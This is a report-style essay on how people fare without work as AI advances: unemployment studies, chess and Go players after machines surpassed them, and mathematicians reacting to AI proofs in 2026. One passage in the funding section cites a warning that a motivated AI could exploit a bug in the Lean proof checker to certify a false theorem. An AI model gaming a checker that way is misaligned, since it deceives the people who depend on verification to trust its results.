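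The trial gives little support to the idea that a monthly payment by itself makes people lastingly happier. It doesn't show that a basic income would fail people without work, because for them the payment would be meant to prevent a loss. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, so few could sensibly have planned their lives around it. Someone with a guaranteed income for life might train as a potter or move closer to her grandchildren.

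### How few hours are enough

If people do need some work, they may not need much of it. *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, uses surveys of more than 70,000 British residents between 2009 and 2018 to look for the smallest amount of work that brings the mental health benefits.

Thrive Global reports that men who moved from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week were about 30 per cent less likely to have mental health problems. Life satisfaction also rose by about 30 per cent among men who worked eight hours a week, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, though women needed 20 hours to reach the same level. Working longer than that added little. Kamerāde told Inverse that in most groups the number of hours people worked, up to 48 a week, made no difference to their mental health.

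People who worked 40 hours a week were in no better mental health than those who worked eight, even though a five-day job fills much more of the week and provides more company than a one-day job. This suggests that people benefit mainly from having a job at all, rather than from the structure and contact it provides, and again points to status.

These were surveys, however, not experiments. People recovering from depression are more likely to find work, and many of those working few hours had presumably chosen to. Someone who wanted 40 hours and could get only eight might be much less content.

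If AI leaves too little work to go round, University of Cambridge researchers on the project would rather share it out in very short weeks than have people give up work and rely on a basic income. Keynes imagined much the same in 1930, and on these figures his fifteen-hour week would be long enough for most men. The proposal works as long as employers have some use for everyone. If machines could do those eight hours of work better too, the state would be paying people just so that they felt employed, and they would probably realise this.

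### What a decisive study would measure

All of this evidence comes from people who had no paid work while the rest of society still worked and still needed workers. The refugees could compare themselves with men who supported their families. German pensioners lived partly on the contributions of younger people with jobs, and many had children who relied on them.

The evidence could make life without paid work look worse or better than it would be if nobody had a job. Unemployed people might no longer feel ashamed if there were no workers to compare themselves with, but pensioners might also lose their contentment if it depends on remembering that they were once needed.

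Marienthal is the closest example of a whole community without work. Only about one family in five there had a member with a regular job. The men were listless even though most of their neighbours were out of work too. This counts against the idea that the harm comes only from comparing oneself with one's neighbours, but doesn't refute it, because the villagers were poor, had grown up expecting to work and knew that people elsewhere still did. For a while they also passed on rumours that a Czech industrialist would restart the looms.

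People who lose their jobs to AI may have less reason to expect the work to come back. To find out whether this makes being unemployed worse, researchers could follow workers from before they lost their jobs, and compare those displaced by AI with those who had similar incomes afterwards but whose employers had moved or gone bankrupt. The study should also include young people who never get a first job, since payroll data from 2026 suggest that firms have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff.

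An experiment could go further by giving everyone in several towns the same secure income for ten years or more. In one town, people would receive only the money. In another, they would also have clubs, classes and sports teams with fixed hours, which would provide structure, company and activity without a job. A third would offer jobs that needed doing. A fourth would offer the same jobs, but everyone would know a machine could do them better.

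If people in the second town did as well as those in the third, they could live well without being needed at work. If people in the fourth did much worse than those in the third, being useful would matter apart from status and routine. The researchers would have to measure each of Jahoda's functions separately, along with mental health and whether participants thought anyone depended on them. They would need many towns of each kind, because local conditions such as a popular choir or a harsh winter could affect the results in any one town.

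Most adults in such towns would have grown up expecting to earn a living, so the results for their children would matter at least as much. Researchers would have to follow a child who was five when the payments began until she was in her thirties, long after most grants run out.

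## Chess and Go after machines became unbeatable

Chess players have known since 1997 that a machine could beat the best of them, and Go players since 2016. Both games still have professionals, pupils and spectators. Chess and Go provide the longest-running evidence of what people do with a demanding intellectual skill after machines become better at it.

### How far ahead the machines are

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a match in New York. For a few years the best humans could still compete with the best programs, but in 2006 the champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a commercial program, Deep Fritz.

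Chess ratings give a rough idea of the gap today. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Stockfish, a free program, has a rating above 3,600 on lists that compare computers with each other. A gap of 720 points gives an expected score of about 0.016, or three draws and 97 defeats in a hundred games. The two scales don't match exactly, because computers rarely play rated games against people.

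Go held out longer because it has far more possible moves. A game lasts around 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, so a complete search would cover roughly 10^360 positions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). DeepMind's program AlphaGo searched only a tiny part of this. One neural network, trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players, suggested moves worth considering, and another estimated the chance of winning from the resulting positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. A year later it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

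In July 2026 the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed about the match in Lantz's *go lives*, puts this head start at about 18 points. A similar program, FineArt, wins around 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. Shin Jin-seo won the last game by 11½ points, so he gave up about seven points of his lead. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The best human can therefore defend a lead against a restricted machine, which is more than most people expected, but nobody thinks he would win a match without a handicap.

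### When a human and an engine beat the engine

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a few weeks earlier. The computers had apparently removed much of his advantage in calculation.

A 2005 online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were good at comparing the programs' suggestions and investigating positions a program was likely to misjudge. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than talent at chess. In his book *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen offered teams of people and machines as a model for the jobs of the future.

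Teams of humans and engines lost their advantage over engines alone during the 2010s. A human partner improves on an engine only by overruling it. If a good correction helps as much as a bad one hurts, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it. In 2005 engines still evaluated blocked positions and some endgames poorly, and a well-prepared amateur could learn where to distrust them. Later engines made fewer mistakes, and people found the remaining ones much harder to recognise. In correspondence chess, where the international federation allows engines, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws.

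Morse thinks that in the KataGo match, Shin Jin-seo was at least as good as KataGo at working out where a sequence of moves would lead, but much worse at judging which of the resulting positions was best. This suggests nearly the opposite of how people often imagine a team of human and machine, with the machine calculating and the human supplying the judgement.

Humans can still find some errors in AI play. Shin Jin-seo has pointed out moves in his own games where he thinks KataGo's recommendation is wrong. Researchers also discovered that KataGo misjudged certain encircled groups of stones, a weakness simple enough for human players to exploit. But the researchers found it by training another AI to play against KataGo, and its developers then trained KataGo on those positions.

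In chess, people remained useful partners for well over a decade after Deep Blue. In Go, programs went from beating their first professional to beating the world's best player in under two years, which left little time for such partnerships. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a job by checking an AI's decisions, especially if AI improves as fast in that job as it did in Go.

But chess has a fixed aim, and both players can see everything on the board. An architect has to find out what a client wants, and the client may change her mind on seeing the first drawings. People could go on choosing what they want even after they could no longer improve the machine's answers. That would keep the client involved in the design, but she might no longer need an architect.

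### Players and prize money

Chess has grown a lot since Deep Blue. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and had passed 200 million by 2025. Those totals include duplicate and inactive accounts, but the site also reported over ten million active members on a single day in January 2023. The number of grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, rose from over 900 in 2005 to about 1,800 in the early 2020s.

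The biggest chess prizes have not grown with the audience. Kasparov and Nigel Short played their 1993 title match for £1.7 million, then worth about $2.5 million. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren also played for $2.5 million in 2024, when a dollar was worth less than half as much.

The chess boom came more than twenty years after Deep Blue and owed little to it. Lockdowns in 2020 gave people time to play online, the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* attracted beginners, and strong players built large audiences by broadcasting their games. Engines helped in smaller ways. Many broadcasts now show a bar with the engine's evaluation of which side is ahead, so casual viewers can tell when a grandmaster has blundered.

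Go has had no comparable boom in East Asia, where most of its players live. *A new era for go* (Kim, 2016) reported claims that 5 to 10 per cent of South Koreans played regularly, especially retired people. In 2021, when the government announced a plan to promote the game, people in their twenties and thirties made up only 9 per cent of players, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized... Skill Measurement Using AI*.

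A committee of the Nihon Ki-in (日本棋院, 2025), Japan's main Go association, warned that continued deficits would eventually make it hard to secure enough working capital. In the year to March 2025, the association's income from membership fees fell by 4 per cent and its general reserves by about 10 per cent, to 1.2 billion yen.

AlphaGo can't have started this decline. Korea had more than 1,000 children's Go classes in the early 1990s but only 300 by 2014, two years before Lee's match (김, 2014, *아동바둑교실 침체원인과 활성화 방안 연구*). Japanese leisure surveys show the number of Go players falling steeply from the 1980s onwards. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a program beat one of the leading champions in 2017, but that same year Fujii Sota, a 14-year-old professional, won 29 games in a row and became a national celebrity. AI may have made Go's problems worse, but a game's popularity seems to depend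 more on whether young people take it up and whether it has stars they want to watch.

Published estimates put the number of Go players in China in the tens of millions, but they are too rough to show a trend since 2016. Sponsors there still pay for professional Go, and in 2025 they launched a new world tournament, the Beihai Xinye World Go Open. Its first winner, Wang Xinghao, also won Korea's LG Cup in June 2026 and received 300 million won (roughly $200,000), according to Star News Korea (2026). Shin Jin-seo earned more than a billion won in prize money in each of the four years to 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*.

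### What professionals learned from the machines

The professional Go players who stayed got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, drawn from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used the Go program KataGo to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move, then compared it with the chance after the move KataGo preferred. The smaller the difference, the higher the move scored on their quality index.

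Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novel moves also came earlier in games. The researchers defined a game's novel move as the first to produce a sequence that did not appear in their records of earlier games. For example, if the first nine moves matched an earlier game but the first ten matched none, the tenth move was the novel one.

They then estimated how quality depended on when a player made the move and whether it was novel. Leaving out adjustments for the player and the stage of the game, the result was

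quality = baseline + 0.60 × After − 0.61 × Novel + 0.52 × After × Novel

where After is 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones, and Novel is 1 for the move that first departed from earlier games. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.1. Before AI, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than an ordinary one. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse, so players could try something new at almost no cost.

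Memorising KataGo's moves can't fully explain the improvement. Quality also rose among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents who had just played a different move from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, where memorising the right answers is very hard because 99 per cent of games had become unique by move 21. The study has no comparison group of professionals who lacked access to AI, but the timing makes another cause unlikely.

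*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from about 750,000 moves. Players improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest, and younger players improved more than older ones.

Professionals often describe the change less happily. Michelle Kim interviewed several of them for a feature in MIT Technology Review, which Griffin (2026) republished as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Every morning Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo, studies the blue spot that marks the move KataGo rates best, and tries to work out why. Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players, had to abandon much of what her father, also a professional, had taught her. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that watching the same openings repeatedly was tiring and painful.

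A Korean analysis found that Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choice 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent. These figures alone don't prove that he imitates AI, because two strong players will often choose the same move. Most of the data that Shin and colleagues used came from before AlphaGo, and about 40 per cent of the opening moves in the full dataset matched KataGo's choice.

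The complaints of sameness are compatible with the rise in novelty. Shin and colleagues counted a game as new if its exact sequence of moves was new, even when it used the same ideas as many others. Morse says professionals learned from AI to break off standard patterns early and combine them in different orders. That would produce many unique games in a similar style.

AI has also given more people access to good training. Women used to find it hard to join the top men's practice circles, but now they can study with the same programs. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Kim Chae-young says that checking men's games with AI showed her that they made mistakes too.

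### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career and 18 international titles. In an interview quoted by the American Go E-Journal, he explained that even if he became the top player, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Five years later, he said that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing", according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024).

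Lee's first explanation is about rank, which seems a poor reason to stop, since chess players had lived with unbeatable machines for over a decade and still wanted to be world champion. He has since given a better one, telling Kim that he learned Go as an art and used to inspire fans by advancing its techniques. Copying moves from an answer key was no longer art to him, and he had lost his reason for playing.

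For Lee, then, Go was partly research. A stronger machine doesn't change how evenly two humans are matched, but it can take over discovering how the game should be played. Shin Jin-seo, who was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee, finds that AI gives him "a reason to keep improving" and believes he can play Go that tells a story only a human can. Age may be one reason they see AI differently, since Shin built most of his career after the machines had won. Lee, who now teaches at a university and designs board games, has become more hopeful about Go. He thinks AI might help two humans play the flawless, evenly balanced game that every professional dreams of.

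### How far the comparison goes

A chess tournament tests which of several people plays best. Stockfish could beat them all, but entering it wouldn't show which person plays best, just as entering a motorcycle in a footrace wouldn't show who runs fastest. As Suits's definition implies, players accept rules that exclude more efficient means. Spectators also seem to prefer games between people. The Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang told Kim that games between AI programs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be thrilling.

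People want a cure or a bridge because it is useful. Nobody would ask radiologists to read scans without a machine that reads them better, just so that patients could admire their skill. The survival of chess is therefore good evidence that people will keep pursuing difficult things when nothing depends on the outcome, but poor evidence that they will keep jobs in medicine or engineering.

Chess and Go are also poor evidence about income. The Go writer John Fairbairn guesses that only about a dozen Japanese professionals can live without teaching (Fairbairn, in *Scenarios for the future of pro go*), and a game can support only so many teachers. Audiences also concentrate on a few stars, and would have to divide their attention further if millions of displaced workers tried to become professional players.

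Even those who play for pleasure need to know that their opponent isn't secretly consulting a machine. In 2019 an official photographed a grandmaster using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation later banned him for six years and took away his title. Organisers now search players and delay broadcasts, and websites compare suspicious games with engines' choices. Morse calls AI cheating in online Go "really prevalent". Reserving other activities for humans would be harder to enforce, because a novelist or a scientist works alone for months and nobody can keep checking whether they use a machine.

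Mathematicians who take comfort from the popularity of chess therefore have to consider Lee's experience as well as Carlsen's. Those who mainly enjoy competing can find human rivals, but those who want to discover something nobody knows are in much the same position as Lee.

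## Mathematicians after the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026 mathematics became the first profession built on hard problems in which machines solved some of the hardest. When machines surpassed people at chess and Go, nobody outside those games had been waiting for better moves. Mathematicians, by contrast, work on questions that their colleagues have wanted answered, in some cases for more than a century, and universities hire and promote them largely for answering such questions. The AI proofs therefore threatened both their reasons for working and their livelihoods.

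### The proofs

| Date | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | The unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | OpenAI's models proved that they can, at least under a smooth outside force |
| 6 October | 372 problems in many fields, including the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI released its models' solutions |
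| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, about how regularly prime numbers occur | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, about whether two similar-looking formulas differ greatly in how hard they are to compute | Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day |

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and Riemann. People had solved only one of them before 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

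Hardly anyone expected this so soon. A month before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, guessed that people and AI would settle the problem together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

People contributed to some of the results. Alpöge steered Claude through repeated attempts, and the Navier–Stokes solution builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, disputes OpenAI's account of how much their work contributed.

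Many of the solutions come with a computer-checked proof, which breaks an argument into steps explicit enough for a program to confirm that each follows from the ones before it. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, the language most often used for this, and no human has read it. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would fill more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, one person would need about 34 years to read it.

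Checking a proof in Lean can make a theorem more certain than most published ones without helping anyone see why it is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, although several AI results without one had failed. He still expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will take years.

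Pagel considers the truth of the Riemann hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news. Hardly anyone doubted it, and computers had already confirmed the first 12 trillion cases. She is more excited by the new links between branches of mathematics that the code probably contains, but nobody knows where in the code they are or which branches they connect.

### What mathematicians felt they had lost

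A week after the Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he didn't expect to be "actually needed" to prove a theorem ever again. If he proved any more, it would be for enjoyment or edification, which he assumed would still be possible. Aaronson is an established professor, though, and he was much more troubled about his graduate students, because he no longer knew what to tell them about their careers.

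Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximations that standard methods give is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast solution. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the messages she sent him on the evening OpenAI released its proof. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "alien craziness".

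Yet she was already reading it. She asked OpenAI's model Astra to state clearly what one part of the argument achieved, and it did so by combining claims from all over the paper. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural construction might exist. Someone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true would have no reason to look for a second proof. Aaronson mentions two consolations for her, that she had been right when many colleagues doubted the conjecture, and that everyone who cared about clearly stated problems was now in the same position. Both concern her standing among other people more than the mathematics.

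*Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Anonymous, 2026), published in October, explains a doctoral student's decision to leave academia after finishing the doctorate. The student loves spending weeks on a lemma (a small result needed for a larger one), failing, going for a walk and trying again, and did not enter the field to "organize, interpret, and curate" the output of machines. The decision was not about job security or the fact that AI could do better mathematics. Still, a person can rarely make a career of finding slowly what a machine would find in an hour. The argument from difficulty misses this loss, because the lemmas are as hard as ever for anyone who declines help.

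Other young mathematicians were angry. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors gathered at Berkeley to hear Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math. Ono warned them that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an audience so frustrated that Ono couldn't finish a slide without more questions. They may have been worried about their jobs, upset about losing the problems to AI, or resentful at hearing this from someone who now worked for an AI company.

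The same mixture of motives appears in the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which mathematicians founded that month. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members find proofs, explore examples and pose questions without AI. By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus's *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

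Those 654 members have accepted a rule against the most efficient means, much as a golfer does. They would probably reject the comparison, because the association maintains that mathematical progress requires human expertise. It also objects to corporate influence and environmental damage. Abbes and Miller (2026) make a similar complaint in *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, comparing the AI proofs to occupation by a foreign power that extracts value and sends it home. A mathematician could share that complaint about the companies and still be delighted by an AI owned by her own university. The membership figures therefore don't show how many people want to keep solving problems for its own sake.

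Nearly all this evidence is testimony from a few months, mostly from people who like to write in public. Some wrote within hours of a shock. They may feel differently in five years, as Lee Sedol did about Go.

### Understanding as the purpose of mathematics

In April, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that proving theorems was never the real purpose of mathematics. He starts from a remark by Bill Thurston, who in 1982 won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

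Bessis illustrates this with his own career. The hard part of what he considers his most innovative paper was finding the right definitions. Once he had them, the main theorem was "shockingly easy to prove", and he never submitted the paper to a journal. He then used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which established his reputation. He thinks mathematicians rewarded theorems because it is much easier to judge whether someone has solved an old problem than whether a new concept is valuable. The system worked well as long as nobody could solve the old problem without a new concept. AI breaks this connection by producing correct proofs that contain no idea other people can readily use.

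He gives an example from early 2026. A group of mathematicians had spent years translating into Lean Maryna Viazovska's celebrated work on how densely spheres can fit together. The start-up Math Inc drew on their progress and finished first, with about 200,000 lines of code that others couldn't easily build on. Somebody could still have tidied the code to help future mathematicians, but they could expect little reward because the company had already taken the credit for being first.

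Bessis also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. The actual proof arrived in seven months and was nearly nine times as long. He had urged mathematicians to explain beforehand that they cared about understanding, because saying so afterwards would make them look like sore losers.

Other mathematicians agree with him. Evans (2026), in *Many choices lie ahead*, asks what difference a theorem would make to human understanding if somebody proved it "in a forest" with nobody there to hear it. Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, says that computers cannot understand things for people.

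Thurston's principle explains why Moshkovitz kept reading and why Pagel wants to know what is in the code. But it gives too little weight to simply knowing that a theorem is true. As Pagel notes, mathematicians have spent a century deriving theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. The proof made all of those theorems unconditional before anyone understood any of it. The principle also doesn't account for the anonymous student. Someone who follows a good explanation may understand a theorem as well as the person who discovered it, but won't have experienced discovering it.

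### Truth, contest, joy and use

Some mathematicians care most about truth. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, points out that if truth is all that matters, society should divide its money for mathematics among people, computers and planks of wood according to how much truth each produces. He avoids this conclusion by saying that mathematics is by definition a human practice. But a government could accept this definition and still decide to pay for the machines' output instead.

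Others do mathematics partly to be the first to prove something. DeepTech reports that an Italian who had worked independently on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript at about the time of Alpöge's announcement. If he had wanted only to understand the problem, he could have polished it for another year. People can still hold contests that exclude machines, as school olympiads do, but these are no substitute for being the first to discover something, because the organisers already know the answers.

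Solving problems for fun survives best, since anyone can choose not to read a proof. Mathematics also remains useful, because a theorem serves an engineer equally well whether a person or a machine proved it. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says mathematics has four functions: discovering truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools and developing people's minds. AI can do much of the discovery and toolmaking without human mathematicians. Mathematics can only remain part of human culture and develop people's minds if people learn it, though they don't necessarily have to discover any.

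### Braverman's case for moving the goalposts

The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, doesn't choose between these purposes. He wants each camp to make its case and the community to decide how to combine them. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Proving a difficult theorem used to settle most questions about whether the work mattered, because mathematicians could judge it by the problems it solved.
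2. Machines can now produce proofs in bulk, so the difficulty of a proof no longer shows that anybody should care about it.
3. Most theorems have no direct practical use and matter because people value them.
4. AI can help people explore and assess questions, but it can't decide what matters to them.
5. A community can make such decisions credibly only if plenty of its members are doing mathematics.

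Therefore mathematicians should continue to do research, and they are entitled to change what they reward.

Critics call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job. If someone discovered how to turn other metals into gold and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering their valuations.

The comparison shows that a proof can become less valuable when proofs become easy to produce, but that is only part of what Braverman needs. Appraisers report a price that buyers and sellers have set, whereas he wants mathematicians to set the value themselves. Even if a department decides to reward exposition, its members can't simply decide to be as thrilled by a clear textbook chapter as they were by the hope of proving the Riemann hypothesis.

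People also move goalposts for different reasons. Aaronson complains about those who say they will take AI seriously once it achieves something, then demand something else when it does. They do this to avoid admitting that their forecast was wrong. A mathematician can instead admit that AI now proves theorems better than people do, and ask what is still worth doing. Changing the goal is legitimate when deciding how people should spend their time, but not when judging whether machines have overtaken them.

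Mathematicians have made such changes before. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a 2014 passage in which Jordan Ellenberg predicted that if machines took over what people then called research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation". He pictured them staying just ahead of the machines. Braverman says explicitly that people should stop trying to stay ahead. He thinks they should do what they find worthwhile even if a machine could do that better too. This makes his position harder to refute, but it also means he can't promise mathematicians that anyone will need their results.

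### Explanation, taste and the choice of problems

Many hopeful plans assume that people will explain what AI proves. Tao has called for a "Math 2.0", in which mathematicians spend less time solving problems and more time digesting results, finding new concepts and exploring the mathematics around a theorem. Brune and van Erven (2026) adopt this idea in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, and insist that people remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value.

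There is some evidence of such a division of labour. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that in June, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the models' weakness was understanding why people do what they do in mathematics. In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

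But Moshkovitz got her explanation from Astra. AI is already better at explaining a proof on request than at writing a readable one, and nothing suggests that explaining is a permanently human skill. Bessis expects machines to eventually overtake people at every creative part of mathematics, including building concepts. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may become better at choosing questions. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all of mathematics. He argues that human understanding could deepen anyway if universities adapt, but thinks it may stall if they don't.

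Madore's claim that computers can't understand for people remains true in one sense. A person has to follow an explanation herself, however good it is, just as she has to do her own exercise to get fit. That is a reason to learn mathematics, but not to learn it from a human researcher if a machine explains it better.

Taste can be divided in the same way. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of geometers tells students that mathematicians must remain the sole judges of whether a result is interesting. An AI trained on what mathematicians have admired might predict their verdicts very well and suggest problems they would never have thought of. Mathematicians would still have the final say about what interests them, as readers do about which novels they like. But nobody pays readers to judge novels, and they don't need ten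 years of training to do it.

### Who would pay for understanding

Braverman notes that only about 8,000 people do academic research in mathematics in the United States, so supporting them costs the country little. Etingof and Gerovitch give other reasons to expect the money to continue: students will probably still want human teachers, universities change slowly, and donors have restricted some endowments to mathematics. These are mostly reasons the decline might be slow. If enrolment fell, teaching would support fewer posts, and an endowed chair does little to help a young mathematician while someone else holds it.

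In November, Dartmouth College cancelled admissions to its mathematics PhD for 2027–28, weeks before applications were due. The programme usually takes seven to nine students a year. According to 科学网's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), the official reason is a review of the department, and the college has given no date for resuming admissions. An unnamed professor there attributed the decision to falling federal support for theoretical research and a change in the college's priorities, but also thought AI was undermining the traditional doctorate.

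The professor estimated that training one doctoral student costs at least $500,000 over five years. Aaronson estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution cost $15 million or more, enough to train about thirty students at that price.

AI is at most one cause of such cuts. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *It Is a Small Math Program* that Dartmouth is trying to cut spending by $50 million, and argues that AI makes small programmes of this kind more valuable. George Washington University suspended five doctoral programmes, including mathematics, for a year to protect funding for existing students. It plans to offer funded places in mathematics again for autumn 2027. An Association of American Universities survey found that 55 research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral students across all subjects in 2026 than in 2025. The survey appeared in July, before most of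 the year's famous proofs.

Another of Braverman's reasons to pay for mathematicians is that society will need them to govern machines. Twenty years ago, people with mathematical training helped build complicated systems. He thinks their job now is to keep humans in charge of those systems, because nobody can govern a machine while deferring blindly to its output. He therefore wants them throughout industry, government and daily life, as one safeguard among several.

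Volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics independently compiled the code for the Riemann proof and confirmed that it passed. People with training can also compare the formal statement with the real hypothesis, which a program that checks only the steps doesn't do. And they can look for faults in the checker. Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug to prove a false statement.

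That work is useful, and it depends on human skill even when nobody can follow the proof. But it would employ few people, and they would need a good grasp of logic and software more than a talent for original research. If Braverman is right about governing machines, there is a stronger case for teaching mathematics widely than for keeping 8,000 people at work on new theorems. He would answer that good teaching and judgement depend on an active research community. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it under these conditions.

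### How the profession has responded

Mathematical institutions have so far produced mainly statements and proposals. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls for action on the use of AI in research. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reported on it in early June. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed another declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which AIM's *AI4Math Workshop* (2026) lists among its starting points. Some prominent mathematicians are advising the companies instead. OpenAI released its 372 results on the recommendation of a group that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

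Hiring is harder to reform, because a list of papers no longer shows what a candidate can do. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. These would test understanding better, but they take more time, and committees may favour candidates who are confident speakers or resemble themselves. Bessis points out that the old emphasis on theorems at least protected mathematicians from nepotism.

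Conferences have the same difficulty choosing papers. Researchers are being surveyed on how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change now that machines prove theorems better than people. The Association for Human Mathematics has set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journals.

### Whether students would still train for it

A mathematician typically spends about ten years as an undergraduate, doctoral student and postdoc before getting a permanent post. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), by three doctoral students at MIT, reports a survey of people in the later part of that training, with 268 anonymous replies from almost 60 institutions. According to DeepTech, nearly 70 per cent of respondents had become less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters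 said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation to do research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty in getting an academic post.

The survey predates the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since. But it began among the organisers' own colleagues and spread from there, and worried people were probably more likely to answer. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the main question, which asks whether the probability of staying has changed, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 per cent to 80 would count the same as someone who had decided to leave.

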